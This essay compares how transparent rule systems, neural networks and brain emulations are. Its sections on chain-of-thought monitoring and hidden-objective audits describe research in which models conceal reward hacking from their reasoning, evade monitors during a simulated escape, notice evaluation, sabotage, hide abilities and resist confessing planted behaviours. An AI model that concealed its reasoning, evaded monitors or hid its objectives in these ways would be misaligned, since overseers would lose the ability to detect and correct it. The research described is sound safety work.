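Asking a system about itself is least reliable when the question is about its goals. Amodei compares it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which has some use but is plainly unreliable. MYCIN avoided this problem because its WHY command could display the same goals that the interpreter used to choose rules. However, the command could display only goals that somebody had written down. The strategy that Clancey reconstructed was also, in a sense, what MYCIN was trying to do, and no command would have displayed it.

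For a neural network, an inspector can look for features related to deception, test the network in many situations or read its written reasoning. Audits of networks with planted goals give some evidence of how well these methods work. For an emulation, the main method is psychological screening, which does not examine its internals.

### One action and the next version

Rule systems are most clearly ahead in explaining why a system acted as it did on one occasion. Some logical systems list the rules they used and also pass assumptions along with each piece of data, as in Muehlhauser's example of an agent design by Fox and Das (2000). If a conclusion turns out to be wrong, an inspector can find the assumption behind it without repeating the whole argument.

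Researchers can sometimes give an account of this kind for a neural network. In one of Amodei's examples, a language model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The feature for Dallas activates the feature for Texas, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". By 2025, researchers had found only a small number of such circuits by hand, and Amodei expected models to contain millions.

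An emulation's operators could replay the same moment while silencing different neurons, as in the fly experiments. But most people wouldn't learn what they wanted to know from an explanation such as "She refused because neurons 4,017 and 88,250 were active."

The last question, about future versions, is difficult for all three architectures. If someone adds the rule "if large flowers, yes" at the top of the hollyhock list, it changes the answer for five of the sixteen combinations. If they add it in third place, after the rule that rejects plants without deciduous foliage, it changes only one. The edit is easy to read in both cases, but its effect depends on the other rules, as it did in XCON.

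Training changes a network's weights slightly instead of adding lines. If it lowers the hollyhock neuron's weight for deciduous foliage from 3 to 2.9, the sums for (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 1) fall from 5 to 4.9, and the output for two of the five hollyhocks changes from yes to no. Anybody can work this out beforehand for four weights, but with billions the practical method is to train a copy and test it. Operators could test an emulation similarly by running a copy through a few simulated months, provided the model's rules for changing synapses were right.

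Someone with access to a system can train a copy and test it without understanding its internals. Neural networks and emulations are therefore easy to experiment on, even though their future behavior is not transparent. Rule systems are more transparent in this respect if people make all the changes by hand, but they lose most of this advantage if a program relearns the rules from new data.

### What written reasoning reveals

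Language models are the best-studied example of a system that is transparent for one question and opaque for another. Many of them write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning in ordinary language, before answering. A monitor, usually another language model, can read it and flag anything suspicious. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a 2026 post, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI adopt an earlier definition of monitorability as how well people can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm. Monitorability in this sense is relative to a question, because it depends on which aspect people are trying to identify.

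Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's plans might appear in its written reasoning. The model may be unable to do the task without writing them down, which they call necessity, or it may tend to write them down even when it doesn't need to, which they call propensity.

The design of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading language models, makes it necessary for a model to write down intermediate results in long calculations. Information passes up through the layers as the model works on a token, and the only way to bring a result from a late layer back to an early one is to write something down. Suppose a model has 60 layers, each layer can do one step of a calculation, and the calculation has 600 steps, each of which depends on the one before. The model then has to go through its layers at least ten times and carry its intermediate results from one pass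 to the next in the text.

A monitor must understand this text to use it. Korbak and colleagues believe people can usually understand it, because models learn from human writing and tend to use words as humans do. But they stress that the text need not contain all the relevant reasoning. A model might write out the long, innocent part of its work and do a short, harmful part internally.

Whether a chain of thought is transparent depends on the question. It is good evidence of how a model solved a long problem. It can also reveal a harmful plan, if the plan is complicated enough that the model has to write it down. Models that cheat or follow malicious instructions often write down that they are doing so, in phrases such as "Let's hack". But an innocent-looking chain of thought is only weak evidence that a model has no bad intentions, since the model can have simple ones without writing them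 down, and it is no evidence of how the model would behave on inputs that nobody has tried.

A rule system's trace does not have this gap. The interpreter records every rule it applies, whereas a language model chooses what to write. Training can change that choice, as Google found in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes what happened when training put direct pressure on the model's reasoning. The run concerned reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. The figures appear in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

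| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61 percent |
| Features of solutions that go with hacking | Up 26 percent |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2 to 36.4 percent |

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and the number grew by the same 26 percent, to 1,260. The shortcuts it did not mention would then have increased from 112 to about 459, while those it mentioned fell from 888 to about 801. An inspector who counted only the mentions would have concluded that the problem was shrinking slightly, and one who counted words about hacking would have thought it was shrinking fast. In a comparable run where the training signal did not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This suggests that the training pressure on the reasoning caused the change, though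 two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

The same text therefore became worse and worse evidence of how often the model took shortcuts, though it could still have been a good guide to how the model solved a particular problem.

Other evidence suggests that models are becoming less dependent on writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives several of the measurements.

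In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing down any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the best earlier model. This suggests that models can now make considerably harder plans without writing them down, though skill at mental arithmetic and algebra may not fully carry over to planning a cyberattack.

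In another test, researchers told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models were better at this than earlier ones, but had difficulty doing it over tens of thousands of words. The test did not measure how often models do this in normal use. In a simulated escape from a restricted environment, a monitor saw the models' actions but not their reasoning. Recent models avoided detection more often than earlier ones, although the monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions.

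Inspection may also change what a model does. In a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored. The first result shows that researchers can still learn a good deal about what models are thinking, but it also makes it harder to answer the question most people care about, which is how the model will behave when it believes nobody is testing it.

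AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes monitors as a core way to stop an agent before it causes harm. The institute considers them still useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trends making AI systems harder to monitor will reverse by themselves.

Wang and colleagues studied where two of these abilities come from. Models could reason better without writing if they were better at predicting text in the first stage of their training or had certain changes to their architecture. A model can gain more control over what it writes through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards, or through training on text from other models. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become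 more intelligent.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports the more hopeful result that developers can train models to write reasoning that is easier to monitor, including models whose monitorability had already declined. It is not yet known whether the gains last through further training or hold up against a model that tries to evade its monitor. The paper also distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail: the text may lack the information, the text may contain it but be hard to understand, or the monitor may misread a clear statement.

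Under the definition above, a better inspector can overcome the last two failures, because they only raise the effort or reflect a poor tool. No amount of reading can overcome the first, because the text adds no information about Q beyond what the prompt contains. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes low-resource tests of legibility and coverage, which correspond roughly to the second and first failures. Coverage also depends on the question, because a text can include every step an inspector needs to follow a calculation but omit what the result was for.

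### Dangers that nobody has listed

Inspectors can only prepare for questions they have thought of. In another passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Fox extended his caution about formal proofs to hazard analysis, testing and fault-tolerant design, because they too rely on designers to predict how and where people will use the system. He thought this unrealistic because countless interactions can occur. A system that is easy to read in general might help inspectors notice problems that no one predicted.

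Cyc's useless theorem prover is a good example. As far as Lenat's account shows, the team discovered the problem without looking for it, and a list of safety questions from ten years earlier might well have omitted it. For neural networks, Amodei hopes for a similarly broad "brain scan" that is likely to find a wide range of problems, including deception, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks, rather than a separate test for each.

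This is the best argument for a general notion of transparency, but people can still miss problems in a system they can read. Cyc's prover had been failing for decades. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people a simple formula for apartment prices, those people became worse at spotting an absurd price. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post expected something similar with source code. Reviewers may assume that the code does what a variable's name suggests, and skip the tests that would have shown otherwise. The commenter preferred having two teams build the same system separately and test each other's version without seeing the code. Another commenter replied that such tests can cover only a tiny part of the possible inputs. Both are right, which is a reason to use some inspectors who can read the system and some who can't.

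Defenders of question-relative transparency could reply that general transparency is just a weighted average over many questions:

T(S) = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + wₙtₙ,

where each t is how well an inspector can answer one question about the system and each w is how much that question matters. This would explain why "rule systems are more transparent" sounds reasonable. Rule systems lead on most of the questions in the table, so they score well with many sets of weights.

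The difficulty is what weight to give to questions that are not on the list. Suppose that inspectors can answer 95 percent of the listed questions about system A and 10 percent of the unlisted ones. For system B, the figures are 75 and 50 percent. If the unlisted questions have a total weight of w, the two scores are equal when

0.95(1 − w) + 0.10w = 0.75(1 − w) + 0.50w,

which gives w = 1/3. B is the better choice if more than a third of what matters is missing from the list. But no one can find out w by studying the list, and the 10 and 50 percent would be unknown as well.

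To estimate the second pair of numbers, someone could collect questions that arose only after earlier systems had been in use for a while, withhold them until the inspectors had finished preparing their tools, and then count how many the inspectors could answer. This would measure general readability as how well inspectors handle questions they did not prepare for. It would work to the extent that future surprises resemble past ones. A list drawn from the history of expert systems, for example, would include many questions about rules that interfere with one another but none about models that detect signs of being tested.

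Even held-back questions don't test everything the Cyc team did, because the team had to think of the question as well as answer it. An inspector could practise that by looking for anything wrong with a system without being told what to look for. This adds a very broad question to the list, "Is there anything here that its operators would want to know about?", and people can score the answers only for systems whose faults they already know.

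The weighted average captures much of what people mean by general transparency, but it leaves out how readability helps against dangers unlike any in the sample. It also has a problem that better sampling can't fix. If five safety questions have equal weight, and inspectors can answer four perfectly but have no idea about the fifth, the system scores 80 percent. That score is no reason to trust the system if the fifth question is whether it is deceiving them, since their other answers may depend on what it chose to show them.

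## Tests in which the right answer is known in advance

Measuring an inspector's error rate requires knowing the right answers. In a known-answer test, the organisers choose a system whose mechanism they already understand, or hide a property in a system, and then score what inspectors find. If some inspectors get only the inputs and outputs, their scores provide a black-box baseline.

This is the only measure considered so far that people can apply to all three architectures without converting rules, weights and neurons into a common unit or writing the question as a formal query. The organisers could give a payment system a rule for approving certain unsigned payments, train a network to approve the same ones, and ask the same inspectors what is wrong with each. They can't yet do this with an emulated human brain, but researchers have used two stand-ins, a computer chip and artificial brain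 tissue.

### A microprocessor studied like a brain

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers understand completely. The Apple I used this chip, and an early Atari games console used a nearly identical version. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that switch on other parts, such as registers, which hold numbers, and an arithmetic unit, which adds them. These parts are made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors.

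An earlier team had photographed the chip and worked out its full wiring diagram, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly, record all 3,510 transistors and disable any of them. Inspectors of a brain emulation would have the same kind of access to a far larger system. The researchers treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play them, so the researchers studied only how each game started up.

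| Analysis | What it returned | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Disable each transistor in turn | 186 that only one game needs | Transistors do simple jobs, such as adding, that belong to no game |
| Compare activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors that track brightness closely | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting it |
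| Look for joint activity among 64 transistors | Weak links between pairs, strong coordination overall | The underlying interactions are very simple |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity predicts another's future activity | Some real influences, such as registers on the accumulator | The accumulator also affects the registers, which the analysis missed in Pitfall |
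| Summarise all the activity as six patterns | Patterns that match the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals are real but explain little about how the chip processes information |

Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from drawing their first frame. Disabling any one of 200 others stopped two games, and any one of another 186 stopped just one. Nearly half of the chip's transistors made no difference when disabled. A transistor whose loss stops only Donkey Kong may still be used by other games. Suppose that only Donkey Kong uses a certain instruction while starting up. Every transistor needed only for that instruction would then look specific to Donkey Kong, even if Pitfall used the same instruction a minute later.

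The analyses produced lists of parts and correlations, whereas an engineer would explain the chip as a hierarchy in which transistors form gates, gates form adders and registers, and these carry out a repeated cycle of instructions. The games also use many functions at once, which makes each one hard to isolate. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more if they had controlled exactly which code the chip was running, or had known to look for adders.

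The study is limited as a measure of transparency because Jonas and Kording knew the answer from the start and judged for themselves whether the results amounted to a satisfying understanding. They set no specific questions and gave no score. Their method answered one question perfectly, which was which individual transistors each game needs to start. The chip was transparent in that respect, but the same results explained almost nothing about how it computes.

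### Artificial brain tissue

The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, is preparing a scored test. Carboncopies' *The Brain Emulation Challenge* explains that no real brain is understood well enough to serve as an answer key, so the foundation's software grows virtual neurons and connects them into circuits.

According to the foundation's newsletter, Carboncopies (2025), the software then trains a hidden function into each circuit and simulates the noisy data a laboratory would get from it, such as microscope images and recordings. Participants receive only these data and have to build a working copy of the circuit. The main score depends on whether the copy performs the hidden function. Secondary scores compare its structure and activity with the original's. In December 2025 the foundation was still preparing to launch the challenge, so there were no participants'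 results yet.

The challenge will test whether people can copy a circuit, so a team could get full marks without knowing what the circuit is for. To measure transparency, the organisers could also ask each team to name the hidden function and predict what the circuit will do after they cut a given connection.

A related prize comes closer to testing what a map of the brain reveals. Carboncopies and the Brain Preservation Foundation support the $100,000 prize, which will go to the first person to read a non-trivial memory, or another learned function, from a static map of synapses. By the end of 2025, nobody had won it, and researchers were still debating what should count as non-trivial.

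### Networks with a known mechanism

Researchers can also build neural networks whose mechanism they know. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. If the program counts opening brackets, the program's author knows which part of the network holds the count and can check whether a tool for finding circuits picks out that part. Suppose the true circuit has 10 connections and a tool returns 12, of which 8 are right. The tool has found 80 percent of the circuit, and 67 percent of the connections it returned are correct.

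Compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, so a tool that works on them may fail on an ordinary network. InterpBench, a collection of networks that Gupta and colleagues published in 2024, is a compromise between the two. The researchers trained the networks in the usual way but added a penalty that pushes each one to follow a chosen circuit and keeps its other parts from affecting the output. The penalty also reduces the problem that Méloux and colleagues found in their XOR networks, where many different circuits computed the same function. Without it, a tool could find a working circuit and still score low because that circuit wasn't the chosen one.

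Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (*Pando*, 2026) trained 720 language models, each to follow a small hidden rule system. Each rule system was a decision tree that tested up to four of ten listed facts to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a car. An AI inspector saw a model's answers to ten inputs, wrote down a rule, and used it to predict the answers to 90 more. Some inspectors also received the output of one tool for looking inside the model.

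The researchers trained some models to explain their answers truthfully, some to give a false explanation based on irrelevant facts, and some to give none. When the explanations were true, reading them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were false or missing, tools that measure how strongly each fact affects the answer improved predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Their output mostly reflected which facts were in the input, not which ones the model used to decide.

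Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2),

where I is the information that the tool's output provides about the model's next answer, beyond what the inspector already has. With I measured in nats, a gain of 5 percentage points requires at least 0.005 nats, or about 0.007 bits. The limit applies to a perfect inspector. A tool that adds no new information could still help a real inspector who would otherwise overlook something.

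These experiments come close to comparing a rule system and a neural network on the same question. The largest hidden rule has 15 tests when written as a tree, and an inspector could read it in a minute or two. When a network has learned the same rule, the best tools for examining its internals do only slightly better than guessing the rule from ten examples.

### Audits for hidden objectives

In tests on larger language models, organisers usually know that they have planted a property, but not how the model carries it out. Marks and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever would get a high score from a reward model, the program that scores answers during training, even where the reward model was wrong. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective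 had three days to find it, and three teams succeeded.

The three successful teams had the model's weights and its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages, so the result doesn't show that access to the weights explains their success. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that success relied heavily on samples of the training data. The organisers would have needed a team with the weights but not the data to separate the effects of the two. The distinction matters for brain emulations because their inspectors would have no equivalent of the training data.

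Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers have therefore begun using AI agents as inspectors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one agent found 7 of 10 behaviours the company had planted in test models.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 56 models. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and was trained not to confess to it. An agent investigates a model, then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour and succeeds if any is right. The agent ran 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

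| What the agent could use besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose opening words are already written | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One-at-a-time versions of the first three tools | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Summaries of test conversations by another auditing program | 30.9% |
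| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

A second AI model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time for the first three tools, none of which examines the internals of the model being tested. Tools that do examine internals helped with some models, raising the average success rate on the easiest group from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On the models with the stronger training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with conversation alone. By the definition in the previous section, access to these models' internals gave this inspector little transparency about their hidden behaviours.

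The agent was partly at fault, because some tools that provided good evidence in separate tests did not help it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. One model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder found features for competitive programming in it, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In two thirds of the runs in which agents could ask a model to continue raw text, they never did. Tools did sometimes help a lot, though. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent found one model's opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without it.

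The best result since then comes from training models to describe themselves. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of models and trained one small add-on that makes all of them report what they have learned. With the add-on attached to the AuditBench models, the agent succeeded 59 percent of the time. The paper reports 53 percent for the next-best tool, but AuditBench's own best figure is 58.0 percent, so the lead may be only about one percentage point.

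Shenoy and colleagues also tested the add-on with a replica of the model that Marks and colleagues had used. The replica's answers disclosed 16 of the 52 habits that served its hidden objective, compared with 2 without the add-on, but never the objective itself. Whether this counts as success depends on what an auditor wants to find. The answers would supply almost a third of the bad habits, but the auditor would have to work out the objective from what those habits had in common.

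### Known faults in programs and rule bases

Software engineers have run tests of this kind for decades. In 1987, Basili and Selby compared three ways of finding known faults in small programs: reading the code, testing the program against its specification without seeing the code, and testing it in a way that runs every statement. The 32 professional programmers found the most faults, and found them fastest, by reading, so access to the code helped them do better than they did without it. Reading gave the 42 advanced students no consistent advantage.

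The same design would work for a rule base, and the hollyhock list shows why the results would depend on the kind of fault. Suppose the organisers delete rule 2, which makes the list wrong for two of the sixteen possible plants. Someone who tests four different plants at random has a 45 percent chance of including at least one of those two. A reader who checks each of the three remaining rules against the original will find nothing wrong, because those rules haven't changed. Only a reader who thinks about how the rules work together is likely to notice the gap. If the organisers had instead swapped "yes" and "no" in rule 1, almost any reader would spot it.

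A single detection rate for "rule systems" would therefore depend on the mixture of faults, just as AuditBench's scores depend on the mixture of behaviours. The rates from existing tests also can't be compared directly, because Basili and Selby's programmers looked for mistakes in programs with a written specification, while AuditBench's agent had ten guesses at a behaviour that nobody had described to it. A direct comparison would require giving the same inspectors the same fault in several architectures.

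### Whether planted properties are easier to find

Software developers also plant faults to estimate how many accidental ones remain, but the estimate can be wrong if the two kinds are not equally hard to find. Suppose reviewers find 40 of 50 planted faults, along with 20 that the programmers made by accident. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the reviewers have found about 80 percent of each, so there were about 25 accidental faults and 5 remain. If accidental faults are only half as likely to be found, the reviewers have found about 40 percent of them, so there were about 50 and 30 remain.

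Training that plants a behaviour in a language model can leave traces that make the behaviour easy to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that versions of the same quirk were about equally strong. Tools that examine a model's internals still found some versions far more easily than others, and the ranking of the training methods by ease of detection changed from one quirk to the next.

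The most realistic method altered data in one of the model's original training stages, and it usually produced quirks that were among the hardest to find. Quirks were also harder to find in models that had picked them up by learning from another model's answers. Szablewski and colleagues tested both kinds of model with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles identified the quirk 41.1 percent of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3 percent of the time in the models that had learned from them.

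Planting can also make a behaviour harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting often damages a model's general abilities. They retrained 80 of the Pando models with a gentler method. In the models whose general abilities recovered most, the hidden rule also tended to become easier to find with the logit lens, which translates activations halfway through a model into words. The logit lens had given no reliable benefit in the original Pando tests, perhaps partly because of the damage. The bias therefore doesn't always run in one direction, so subtracting a few points from every score would not correct for it.

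It is better to test inspectors on behaviours that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its cause. The language model Gemma, for instance, gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. Renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30. An AI predictor then had to say, without running the experiment, whether an edit would change the behaviour. The measured effect of each edit is the known answer.

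Three internal tools that had helped in earlier audits, including sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, gave the predictor no advantage. The researchers suggest that a planted quirk stands out because the tools detect a concept that is out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, where it looks normal. The tools' output generally mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but one tool's output linked the two for only 0.6 percent of the edits that mattered.

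This is good evidence that success with planted behaviours does not guarantee success with natural ones. However, the two tests also involved different tasks. An auditor has to discover what is strange about a model, whereas the predictor already knew the behaviour and had to judge one possible cause. A tool might help with the first task and not the second, even if both concerned natural behaviour.

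### Inspectors who know there is something to find

AuditBench's agent is told that the model has a planted behaviour, and nine wrong guesses don't count against it if the tenth is right. A real inspector doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and has to be able to conclude that a system is safe. A test of that ability has to include systems with nothing planted in them. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that included two. A person working with an AI agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the harmless ones.

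The result is encouraging, but the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, and two harmless models are too few to estimate the rate of false alarms. An inspector who wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still have a one in four chance of clearing both.

False alarms matter most when the property is rare. Shenoy and colleagues tested their add-on on two models trained to hide their abilities, which ten methods had failed to identify reliably in an earlier auditing game. With the add-on, 33.0 percent of these models' answers claimed some behaviour of this kind, compared with 15.8 percent for similar models without it. Suppose that one model in 100 really hides its abilities. After a single such answer, the probability that the model is one of them is

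(0.01 × 0.330) / (0.01 × 0.330 + 0.99 × 0.158) ≈ 2 percent.

More answers would help, but less than if they were independent, because a harmless model that makes the false claim once may well repeat it.

The answer key can also be wrong. Before using 13 of the AuditBench models, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning (2026)* checked whether each one really had its stated behaviour. The behaviour had to appear in more than half of the answers to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than in the original model. Only seven models passed. The other six may have weaker versions of their behaviours, but an inspector who reported nothing unusual in one of them might have been right and still been marked wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues also did not remove the odd habits that their models had before the training, so an agent could find a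 real problem and receive no credit because nobody had planted it.

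## Translation between architectures, tools and inspectors

The hollyhock rule list, tree and neuron all compute the same function. If people can rewrite any system in a form they find easier to read, its original form may not matter much. That depends on how long the new version is, how much it leaves out and who has to read it.

### Exact translation and its cost

*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows how to turn a neural network into a decision tree with exactly the same outputs. The method is simplest for networks built from ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive sum unchanged and replace a negative one with 0. Each neuron is therefore either on or off, and once it is known which are on, only multiplication and addition remain, so the output is a weighted sum of the original inputs. The tree checks whether each neuron is on, one at a time, and each leaf holds the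 weighted sum for one combination of results. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that such a tree exists for every ReLU network in which information only moves forward.

Aytekin trained a network with four hidden neurons to square numbers between −2.5 and 2.5. Four tests give 2⁴ = 16 leaves, but no input can reach most of them. A number below −1.16, for example, is always below 0.32 too. Five leaves remain:

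| Input x | Output |
|---|---|
| Below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| Above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

This is much easier to read than the network's 13 parameters. A reader can see that the network gives 0.64 for the square of 1 and 0.88 for the square of −1, when both should be 1. Far outside the training range, it gives about 32 for the square of 10.

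Each extra neuron can double the number of leaves. The number of reachable leaves also depends on how many inputs the network has. With two inputs, each neuron in the first layer splits the plane along a line, and m lines divide a plane into at most 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 regions.

| Neurons in one layer | Most leaves possible | Most leaves reachable with two inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 11 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 56 |
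| 20 | 1,048,576 | 211 |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2,081 |

With 64 or more inputs, all 1.8 × 10¹⁹ leaves can be reachable. Aytekin calls a tree of that size intractable, but points out that people could also prune the leaves that no training example reaches. This would be risky in a safety inspection, because a rare failure is likely to be in one of those leaves. The tests are also harder to read than those in an ordinary tree, because each one compares a weighted sum of all the inputs with a threshold. For a photograph, that sum could have thousands of terms.

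Networks can be much shorter than trees because the branches share weights. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that M neurons are enough to represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves.

Translation also works in the other direction. *Programming by Rewards* (2020) describes how to write any decision tree as a three-layer network, with one neuron in the first layer for each test. The construction first fills out the tree until every path has the same length, so the hollyhock tree, with four tests, would need 15 such neurons. In *Editable XAI* (2026), users write a tree and the software converts it exactly into a network. That network is transparent to the person who wrote the tree, because they know what every neuron tests, but not to someone who received only the weights and would have to work this out.

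An exact decision tree for a brain emulation would be far too large to build. Each of the 127,400 neurons in the fly brain model either spikes or doesn't at each step, so a tree for one step could need 2¹²⁷⁴⁰⁰ leaves, a number with more than 38,000 digits.

The effort of inspecting a system includes any effort spent translating it and reading the translation. Aytekin shows that trees and networks can compute the same functions, but translating a network into a tree makes it easier to inspect only when the tree is small.

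### Approximate translation into programs

People can get a shorter translation by accepting an imperfect one, or by rejecting networks that don't translate well. Muehlhauser's post for MIRI mentions methods for extracting readable rules from networks so that engineers could analyse the rules for safety. He considered these methods fairly primitive.

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the process for recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. They first looked for the smallest network that did a task perfectly. For adding binary numbers, about 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into four tight clusters, which is what one would expect if the network were storing two bits. The software tried each way of assigning bits to the clusters and kept the one that gave the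 shortest program. One bit turned out to be the current digit of the answer and the other the carry:

```
digit = carry XOR a XOR b
carry = 1 if carry + a + b > 1, else 0
```

This is the column addition that children learn. The researchers then used a verification tool to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, whereas they could only test the network on examples.

A translation counted as a success only if the program was always right. The networks had learned all 62 tasks perfectly, and the method succeeded on 32 of them. It failed when the hidden states were too noisy to sort into distinct values, and when a network stored information in continuous quantities, as one did when tracking which number had appeared most often.

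A program can also be hard to read. One network learned to add up the last five numbers in a list, and the software produced two working Python programs from it. Without a step that simplifies the weights, the program's variables start at values such as 198 and 483 and change by formulas such as b − c − d − e + x + 480. With that step, the program stores the last five numbers and adds them.

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) translated networks approximately to compare different kinds of model. They trained about 40,000 simpler models to imitate expert networks that control simulated robots or play games. The method that generally worked best was to let the simpler model act, record what the expert would have done in each situation, and train the model again on those records.

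They then "unfolded" the best models into plain Python, with every operation written out. They used each program's running time as a proxy for how hard it is to work through one decision by hand, and its size in bytes as a proxy for how hard it is to read in full. Without unfolding, large and small models of the same kind got almost the same scores, because software libraries hid the differences. After unfolding, trees ran faster than networks, but networks could be smaller than trees.

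Kohler and colleagues measured how much the translation reduced reward, the score a model earns in its task. A small network offered the best compromise between reward and simplicity for landing a spacecraft, and a tree did so for the video game Pong. No simple model played Seaquest, a game described by 180 numbers, well enough to count as a solution. The study had no human participants, so its measures rest on earlier findings about what people find easy to read.

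Reward is also a poor measure of what the translation loses for an inspector worried about rare behaviour. Suppose an expert network does something dangerous in one situation in 100,000, and the simpler model learns from 100,000 recorded situations. There is a 37 percent chance that the dangerous situation is not among them. Even if it is, the simpler model can leave out the dangerous behaviour and lose almost no reward. This may make it safer to use than the network, but anyone who reads it to find out whether the network is safe will be wrongly reassured.

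### Compact proofs

An inspector can avoid this problem by proving something about the original network and assuming the worst about every part that the explanation leaves out. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. They looked for short proofs of lower bounds on the models' accuracy, which averaged 99.92 percent.

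The longest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. Shorter proofs use an explanation of how the model works. The model gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one less than it, then copies the numbers with the most weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Gross and colleagues also proved that a model of this kind is right on a complicated input if it is right on a set of related simpler ones, so they had to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. Their shortest proofs split the model into parts and take the worst case for each.

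| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Take worst cases part by part | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than 5 percentage points. The third is only 16 times shorter than the second but loses another 25.

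The last two proofs are about equally long, so the difference between their results shows how much a better explanation helps. Suppose two parts of a model depend on the same input number. When it is 1, the first part adds 5 to the score of the right answer and the second subtracts 5. When it is 2, they do the opposite. The total is always 0, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gets −10, as if the number could be 1 and 2 at once. Knowing that both parts depend on this number lets us add their effects before looking for the worst case, which gives 0. The third proof makes this refinement.

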